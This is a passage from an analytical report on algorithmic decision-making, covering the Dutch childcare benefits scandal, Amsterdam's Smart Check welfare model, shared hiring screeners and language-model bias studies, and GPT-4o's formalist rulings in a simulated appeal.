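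In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on new laws, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. According to *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of an earlier inquiry by the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of parliament), the cabinet refused. It argued that the benefits office made so many payments that it had to run like a machine, and that exceptions would disrupt it. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

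Officials then took an "all-or-nothing" approach to mistakes. Suppose a parent called Sanne has a childcare bill of €10,000, and the benefit covers 90% of it. She receives €9,000 but cannot document €200 of the bill. With a proportional correction, she would be entitled to 90% of €9,800, or €8,820, and would owe €180. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she owes the full €9,000. If officials also decide that she acted with intent or gross negligence, she cannot pay in instalments.

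Enforcement grew harsher after 2011, especially once it emerged that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to tackle organised abuse. The inquiry describes an "80/20" approach to whole groups of parents, in which officials accepted the risk of harming honest people who could not escape it.

When parents went to court, judges usually applied the same rule. The Council of State, which also hears appeals, abandoned the all-or-nothing approach only on 23 October 2019. The inquiry concluded that the law had never compelled such harsh treatment, so officials and judges had some room to be lenient but did not use it. A second inquiry reached a similar verdict in 2024. Its main conclusion, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*,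 was that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens.

### What the risk model did

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the tax authority adopted its "risk classification model" in 2013. The model had self-learning elements and selected applicants who were supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate claims. The authority suspended their payments and investigated them, so selection could hurt even a parent who had made no mistake.

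One of the model's indicators used nationality. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that this was unlawful, because the tax authority could have used less intrusive data, and discriminatory, because nothing objectively justified the difference in treatment.

Officials also discriminated without the model. When searching for organised fraud, they looked up the nationalities of people under investigation, and the regulator reached the same two conclusions about this practice. The tax authority had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reports that the authority should have erased these records in January 2014 and that the regulator fined it €2.75 million.

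The model therefore influenced who came under suspicion, but it did not set the size of anyone's debt. Sanne would owe €9,000 whether a model, a tip-off or a random draw had led officials to her file. It is unclear how many families the model itself harmed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that over six years the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. That figure does not separate parents whom the model selected from those whom officials targeted as a group. The 2020 inquiry does not provide this breakdown either, because parliament excluded risk profiles and blacklists from its remit.

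Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, caused a different kind of harm because it departed from earlier practice. Officials had normally used records of what a welfare recipient earned each fortnight. Robodebt instead took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported no income. The government then demanded money back for the months without income. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Comparing Robodebt's results with officials' earlier calculations for the same people would have exposed the error. The same test would have shown no error in Sanne's bill, because officials were already charging parents that much.

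The Netherlands also had SyRI, a national system that combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind it, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) warns about outdated data. If someone once had too much in savings to qualify for welfare but has since spent the money, an algorithm will judge them wrongly unless the city has updated its records.

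### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser at the city. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, without bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

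The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application would turn out to be "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its builders left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Smart Check scored each application and flagged those that scored above 0.56.

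According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

Before using the model on real cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the journalists checked the city's work. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly, but the differences did not change the main results.

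The same model could look biased against either group, depending on the measure. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
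| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, the model flagged about 346 Dutch people, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 non-Dutch people, 177 of them wrongly. A flag on a Dutch applicant was therefore more likely to be a mistake, but among applicants with nothing wrong, non-Dutch people were far more likely to be flagged.

The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of the whole group, because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigation. A model can meet this standard and still be more likely to flag a blameless person in one group than in another. The percentages imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation, compared with 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, it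 would meet the city's standard, but a blameless Dutch applicant would have a 26% chance of being flagged and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance. Both measures can be equal across the groups only if the groups contain the same proportion of blameless people or the model makes no wrong flags.

By the city's measure, the first version of the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city took the unusual step of running the same test on its caseworkers, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

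### Changing the weight of past cases

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. If each of those 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases counts as 1.25, both sets add up to about 50. In the Western group, the 40 who deserved investigation count as 1.25 each and the other 60 as 0.83, which gives the same balance. The model is then less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as signs that someone should be investigated.

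In tests, the new weights nearly removed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the share of flags that were wrong became less equal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Parents caring for children full time had also been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the new weights widened this gap, which the city had not looked for.

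Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that removing bias against migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes. Each added characteristic leaves fewer cases to test, so such biases are hard to detect.

The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment. Its members considered it disproportionate to run every application through an algorithm when only about 3% were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

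### What happened in the live pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking out applications that deserved investigation. The bias also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

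This was the same direction as the caseworkers' bias in the earlier test, but the pilot does not show whether the model was better or worse than they were. According to the joint investigation, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' technical account describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening, which left the city unable to compare the model's bias directly with theirs. With so few applications, chance might also explain part of the reversal.

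Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not say definitively that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

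Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### The people nobody checked

Smart Check's builders had no results for people the city never investigated, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. New weights could not solve this problem. If caseworkers apply different standards to different groups, the records can also make equally honest groups appear to differ in honesty.

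In a hypothetical city, 5% of Dutch applicants and the same share of non-Dutch applicants have made a serious error. Caseworkers send Dutch applicants to investigators on slight suspicion, but non-Dutch applicants only when the signs are stronger.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Applicants with a serious error | 250 | 250 |
| Investigations | 400 | 300 |
| Errors found | 160 | 180 |
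| Error rate among people investigated | 40% | 60% |

The caseworkers have treated Dutch applicants worse, investigating 240 blameless Dutch people, compared with 120 non-Dutch. Yet errors were more common among the non-Dutch applicants they investigated, and a model trained on these 700 investigations will learn that pattern. Leaving out nationality may not prevent this. The builders also cannot assume that the other 9,300 applicants were blameless, because 160 of them had errors that nobody found.

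This could explain why Smart Check's first version leaned in the opposite direction from Amsterdam's caseworkers. If the caseworkers also sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds than non-Dutch applicants, their records would make non-Dutch applicants look riskier. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, said caseworkers may instead have made more mistakes about some ethnic groups, and a model would learn those mistakes as if they were correct. The published results do not show which happened.

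The selection of past cases also helps explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the investigations in its training data had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher cut-off score could easily have reduced the number of flags, but that the new bias would have been harder to explain or remove.

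Repeated use could preserve the skew, as in the urn model of policing, if each new version learned only from people the previous one had flagged. Checking some people at random breaks this dependence, because everyone then has a known chance of selection. Amsterdam announced in a 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias played a role.

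Random checks burden the people who undergo them. In the imaginary city, 1,000 random investigations would find about 50 errors and subject about 950 blameless people to investigation. A city can reduce that burden by making the checks gentler, for instance by asking for a missing document before sending anyone to an applicant's home.

### Can a fair selection model repair a harsh rule?

Suppose inspectors check 200 parents, and one in ten has made the same €200 mistake as Sanne. A biased model picks 150 parents from migrant families and 50 from other families, so 15 parents from migrant families and five others each lose €9,000. A fair model picks 100 from each group, so ten parents in each group lose €9,000 apiece. The losses are now split equally between the groups, but parents still lose €180,000 in total.

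A more accurate model would increase the total amount parents lose. If it found mistakes in one check out of five, 40 parents would lose €360,000. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do harm in this way where an institution already rewards the wrong thing, and here the system could do it while being both fairer and more accurate. Changing the repayment rule has a much larger effect. If officials kept the biased model but asked each parent only for the €180 they owed, the 20 parents would repay €3,600 in total.

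Selection and consequences must each be fair, so a proportionate rule would not make the biased model acceptable. Migrant parents would still face more suspicion, and a suspended payment can leave a family unable to pay for childcare even if an investigation later clears them.

Whether a model is acceptable can also depend on what happens to the people it selects. Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), an advisory opinion on welfare checks in Rotterdam, accepts risk profiling only under strict conditions. Its committee would allow more use of personal characteristics if the checks were less about suspicion and more about offering help. De Zwart similarly asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Someone wrongly flagged by such a system might get an unnecessary letter rather than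 an investigation.

Amsterdam explained in its 2024 letter that Dutch social security law treats every breach of the duty to provide information as fraud. The city planned to lower fines, distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate abuse and shorten repayment periods for debts that people had run up by accident, but only the national government could change the law.

### The five questions

The childcare debts matched what officials were already demanding, but no one has published a comparison of the risk model's selections with those staff made before it. Smart Check's first version learned from the city's own investigations but had the opposite bias to the city's caseworkers, so training a system on an institution's records does not guarantee that it will copy the institution.

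The first version of the model meant to be fair was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The corrected version appeared less biased than the caseworkers in tests, but not in actual use. Nobody can say whether the earlier childcare model was worse than letting officials choose by themselves, because the officials also discriminated by nationality.

The all-or-nothing approach was already in place when the model came into use in 2013, and the courts did more than any software to preserve it. The model may have spread the harm by bringing more parents to officials' attention, but showing this would require knowing which parents they would otherwise have checked. Automated screening for fraud did spread to other parts of Dutch welfare. Amsterdam and Leiden had long used a scorecard that included gender, parenthood and neighbourhood, and Rotterdam suspended its own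 fraud model after Lighthouse Reports found it biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

Sanne would notice her debt at once, unlike Ruth, who never knew an algorithm had passed her over for a nurse's care. But she could not see why officials had chosen her, and the courts would not help. Even the data protection authority struggled to get accurate answers. It received a tip about the use of nationality in April 2017. That July, the tax authority denied using nationality to select parents for extra checks, and the head of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019. Amsterdam, by contrast, gave journalists its code and listened to welfare recipients, though it overrode their main objection.

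Civil servants warned in August 2013 that reclaiming the full benefit severely punished parents who had made an innocent mistake. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's conduct in 2017, but the government treated the few hundred families in that report as an isolated case. The courts changed course six years after the first warning, and the cabinet introduced a flat payment for victims only in January 2021. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) presents the payment as a way to compensate them quickly. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped Smart Check within months of the pilot. The city had been looking for bias from the start and had caseworkers ready to take over.

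## Hiring: the same screening system used by many employers

Amazon, like Amsterdam, built a model to screen applicants and abandoned it after finding that it was biased. The tool ranked job candidates and favoured men over women (Duffy, 2025, *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday’s hiring tech*). Reuters, which revealed the project in 2018, reported that the tool had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down any that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

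Amazon's tool could affect only people who applied to Amazon. Many employers now buy screening software from the same few suppliers, so an applicant may face the same preferences at one company after another.

### How past hires become the standard

One such supplier is pymetrics, whose records Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from people chosen at random from its own database.

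Suppose 80% of a bank's analysts take big risks in the games, compared with 40% of people in the database. The model will favour risk-takers. The bank's records can't show whether risk-takers make better analysts or the managers who hired them just liked that kind of person, because the records include no one those managers turned down. If the bank later retrains the model on the people the model selected, risk-takers will make up an even larger share of the examples.

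A model trained to predict job performance instead of managers' hiring decisions could correct some of the managers' mistakes, but only among the kinds of people they were willing to hire.

### When every employer rejects the same people

*Outcome homogenisation* occurs when many institutions use the same or similar systems and therefore reject or fail the same people. Suppose Priya is suitable for jobs at ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants. The chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million (0.3¹⁰) if they decide independently, but 30% if they all use the same system.

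Each employer is as accurate as before and would find the same 30% error rate if it audited its own decisions, so none of them could tell from its own records that some applicants had been rejected by every employer.

Real cases lie between these extremes, partly because employers rarely all use the same system. If five of the ten share a system and the other five decide independently, the chance that everyone rejects Priya is 0.3⁶, or about 730 in a million.

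Employers without software also tend to agree about applicants, since they look for similar skills and may share prejudices. Suppose one suitable applicant in ten has a long career gap, and each employer rejects 90% of these applicants and 23.3% of the rest, which still averages 30%. Even if the employers never share a system, about 3.5% of suitable applicants would be turned down by all ten, nearly all of them people with career gaps.

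To measure homogenisation, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently:

H = (share failed by every system) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the first system's failure rate, f₂ is the second's, and so on. A score of 1 means the systems fail the same people no more often than they would by chance.

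In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in commercial systems that process text, images and speech. On one dataset of spoken digits, three companies' systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If these failures were independent, all three systems would have failed together on 2.7% of recordings. They did so on 12.9%, so H is about 4.9. Shared failures were more common than independence would predict on all eleven datasets.

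Improving a system did little for the people whom every system failed. Cases that every other system also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes a system could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. A company can therefore report rising accuracy while these people see little benefit.

Sharing components does not always make models' results more uniform. In the 2022 experiments, models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. But image models built on one shared general-purpose model gave less uniform results than models trained from scratch. Toups and colleagues found that, relative to chance, two dermatologists made the same mistakes about skin images even more often than two AI models did.

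### When a more accurate algorithm makes hiring worse

Sharing a system can hurt employers too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own manager's ranking or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for both firms.

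Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to an employer. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, say 0.5 for a manager and 0.46 for the algorithm. The manager then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

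| | Rival uses a manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a manager | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm hires better people by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, the quality of their hires averages 61.8, less than the 62.1 they would get if both relied on managers. The firms share a ranking, so the one that chooses second must take the algorithm's second choice. A manager judging independently may spot someone better.

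The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and a much more accurate algorithm would eliminate it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That is reassuring about the average quality of hires but not about Priya's prospects, since employers can fill every job with good people and still reject her each time.

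Whether her exclusion is unjust depends on the alternatives to the shared system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel that excluded people could reasonably object to such a system if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to others. If 100 suitable people compete for ten jobs, 90 won't get one, however employers choose. More varied screening would not add jobs, but over several rounds of hiring it could keep the same people from being rejected every time.

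### One supplier and 156 employers

The pymetrics records are the best available evidence on whether this happens in real hiring. They cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, because a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications, more than recruiters could read.

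Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation from the models. Among those who applied for ten, 4% received none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but the researchers' own baseline accounts for that variation and was still significantly lower than the observed rates.

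Some of the agreement came directly from how the screening worked. Forty-two models each screened applicants at more than one company, and pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days. A person who played badly once could be screened on the same results for most of a year.

But when pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, at least 52 of the models recommended each person. The difficulty was finding the jobs that used those models. If applicants chose among positions connected to the ones they had already tried, they would need about 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

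For a human comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common in that experiment as it would be if employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess of such rejections in their own data may be distinctive to centralised screening.

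The comparison probably makes human employers look more independent than they are. The economists made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, which gives employers reasons to agree about them. The career-gap example produced a rate close to 4% without any shared software. A fairer test would track the same real people as they apply to employers that use pymetrics and employers that don't.

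The records also show that averages can hide racial gaps. US regulators generally look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. These gaps appeared even though the games do not ask about race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model.

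### Language models as résumé screeners

Employers increasingly use language models to read résumés, and researchers test these models by changing only the name on an application. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) used more than 500 résumés to test three models that score how closely a résumé matches a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of statistical tests and women's names in 11%. These percentages measure how consistent the preference was, but not how many people would lose an interview.

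Later results look quite different. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to call candidates for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a typically Black or typically white name. These are some of the results:

| Model | Release | Advantage for white names, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 |
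| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names, as human employers had, by slightly more than the 1.6 points found in the experiment with 83,000 applications. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. The results for sex were similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and most later models favouring women.

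Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave acceptably changed the direction of the bias. If so, a model trained on biased text won't necessarily repeat the bias, but replacing one group's disadvantage with another's doesn't solve the problem. The study tested only one model, from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation of models as a whole.

Small changes to a bias test can affect the results as much as the applicant's race does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage. Vohra and Ravikiran found that none of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but that asking models to rank people instead of rating them affected the results about as much as demographic group did. According to *Linguistic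 Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), some models favoured non-white candidates when a job advert used inclusive language and penalised them when it used language about cultural fit. An employer therefore can't rely on someone else's audit to show that a model will treat the employer's own applicants fairly.

Homogenisation can occur even without racial bias. In a simulation described in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick a quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been rejected correctly because they were poor candidates for the job.

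Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced part of the problem to *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. They tested ten models on invented applicants for 76 occupations, before and after post-training. Post-training made the models better at choosing qualified people, but it also made them agree more. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

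Much of that increase probably reflects agreement about qualifications, which employers want. But post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten models. Exclusion rates across groups defined by race, sex and age ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, mainly because of age. Human employers' biases vary a lot from company to company, so an older applicant rejected by one may still be called back by another. That becomes less likely if every company's model has the same bias.

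### Whether recruiters correct the software

Many employers keep a person in charge of the final choice, which helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the system. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

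Professional recruiters may take more care than the participants, who were not choosing their own future colleagues. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which recruiters at employers with fewer applications shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. Recruiters with thousands of applications are much less likely to look that far down the list.

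### A model that tries unfamiliar candidates

The strongest evidence that hiring algorithms need not preserve old preferences comes from *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman. The paper uses records from a Fortune 500 company's recruitment for professional jobs to compare two ways of choosing whom to interview. A conventional model picked the applicants who most resembled past successes. The other model also raised applicants' scores when its predictions about them were uncertain, so it sometimes chose people from backgrounds the company knew little about.

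In a hypothetical example, a company has interviewed 200 graduates of Northfield University and hired 60 (30%), but has interviewed only four from Easton and hired one (25%). The conventional model ranks Northfield graduates higher and will keep doing so, since the company won't interview enough Easton graduates to learn more about them.

An exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which can simply be the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of interviews. The bonus raises Northfield's score by 3 points to 33% and Easton's by 22 points to 47%, so the company interviews 36 more Easton graduates. If it hires 17 of them, Easton's rate rises to 45%, and the company has found good people whom the conventional model would have passed over. If it hires only five, Easton's rate falls to 15% and its score to about 21%, and the model ranks Northfield graduates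 higher again. In that case, the company has made about six fewer hires than it would have expected from interviewing 36 Northfield graduates instead.

The economists measured applicants' quality by how likely the company was to hire them, and both of their models chose better applicants by this measure than the company's recruiters had. The conventional model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters, while the exploring model selected more, so the company could have improved both quality and diversity.

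This weakens the claim that learning from past decisions inevitably entrenches them. It also shows that systems built the usual way can be worse for diversity than the people they replace, even as they improve quality. The test used historical records, so the economists had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done. If the company's managers were prejudiced in making the final choice, both models would have learned from that prejudice.

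### The Workday case and new laws

The most important legal test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. According to Duffy, Mobley sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Workday denies discriminating and says that its technology considers only qualifications and that employers make their own decisions.

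Mobley sued in 2023, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024 and let people with age claims join as a group in May 2025. In June 2026 she largely rejected another attempt to dismiss it (Black Enterprise, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, 2026). In July she refused Workday an early appeal on whether applicants can sue over a practice's unequal effects on older people (Morse, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*, 2026).

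The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue together. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject a class that could include millions of people and to dissolve the existing group of more than 15,000. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports Workday's argument that each customer sets up and uses the software differently. A hearing on the class is due in March 2027.

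Whether Workday's software worked in much the same way for every employer also matters for homogenisation. If it worked differently, as Workday says, employers may reject different people, and an applicant who fails at one company has a real chance at the next. If it worked in much the same way, applicants have a stronger case for suing together and more reason to worry that one system shut them out of many jobs.

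The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, which imposes duties on suppliers and employers. Those duties were set to begin in August 2026, but the amendment that delayed the rules for police systems also postponed them to 2 December 2027. New York City already requires bias audits of hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues point out that employers there have discretion over whether the law covers them, and that the city's guidance does not address gaps that appear only when auditors examine each position.

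California's newest law on automated employment decisions covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Signed on 30 September 2026 and in force from July 2027, it forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must check the decision against other evidence or the underlying data. The law does not define "primarily", according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. An earlier bill would have covered hiring as well, but the governor vetoed it in 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

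### The five questions

The pymetrics models learned to favor people who resembled current employees, but nobody has published a comparison of their recommendations with the employers' earlier choices. GPT-3.5-turbo matched the racial bias of American employers fairly closely. Later language models mostly did not, so results from 2023 are a poor guide to what employers can buy now.

Whether software is worse than recruiters depends on the measure. Several recent models show smaller racial gaps than human employers do. Both models in *Hiring as Exploration* chose successful candidates more often than the recruiters did, but the conventional model was worse for Black and Hispanic applicants. Software may also make it more common for applicants to be rejected by every employer they apply to, but the pymetrics study lacks a close enough human comparison to prove this.

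Hiring offers clearer evidence of spread than the earlier cases, because several companies sometimes screened applicants with the same pymetrics model. Any preferences the model had learned affected screening at all of them, including any company that would not have shared those preferences. No study shows that the software made a preference last longer than it would have if recruiters had done the screening.

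Priya would struggle to notice the problem because she sees only her own rejections, and each employer sees only its own applicants. The supplier can see the whole pattern but has little reason to publish it. Experts quoted in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that lawsuits are rare partly because many applicants do not know employers use such software.

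Amazon could drop its tool on its own. Undoing the effects of a widely shared system takes much longer, and Mobley's case will be about four years old when Lin hears arguments about the class. If she dissolves the group of 15,000, its members can still sue, but only individually.

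## Courts and public agencies: what is lost when rules are applied exactly

The pymetrics models learned from employers' choices, but language models learn law largely from published opinions, in which judges justify their decisions by the rules and may leave out their actual reasons. In experiments since 2025, these models applied legal rules more strictly than judges did. *Discretion* is an official's freedom to depart from a rule or a usual practice in a particular case. Officials use it to correct injustices, but also out of prejudice or carelessness, and a system that always follows the rule removes all of these departures.

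Courts already use AI in smaller ways. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, mentions surveys in which most federal judges said they used AI tools in some way. It also describes the American Arbitration Association's platform for AI-driven arbitration. Posner expects judges to rely on AI behind the scenes but doubts that it will replace them.

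### A war crimes appeal in four versions

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed the experiment, and 31 US federal judges and a group of law students had already taken part. The case came in four versions, in which the defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's ruling either followed precedent (earlier decisions on the same question) or went against it.

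GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, and the students' decisions were similar. The defendant's portrayal swayed the judges, who paid less attention to precedent.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* is a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran (2025) lightly edited. It describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

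The two researchers call GPT-4o a *formalist*, meaning it decides by legal rules alone. They see the judges' flexibility as a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They also argue that if experienced judges are better at the job than students, and GPT-4o decides like a student, it is probably a worse judge than the experienced ones.

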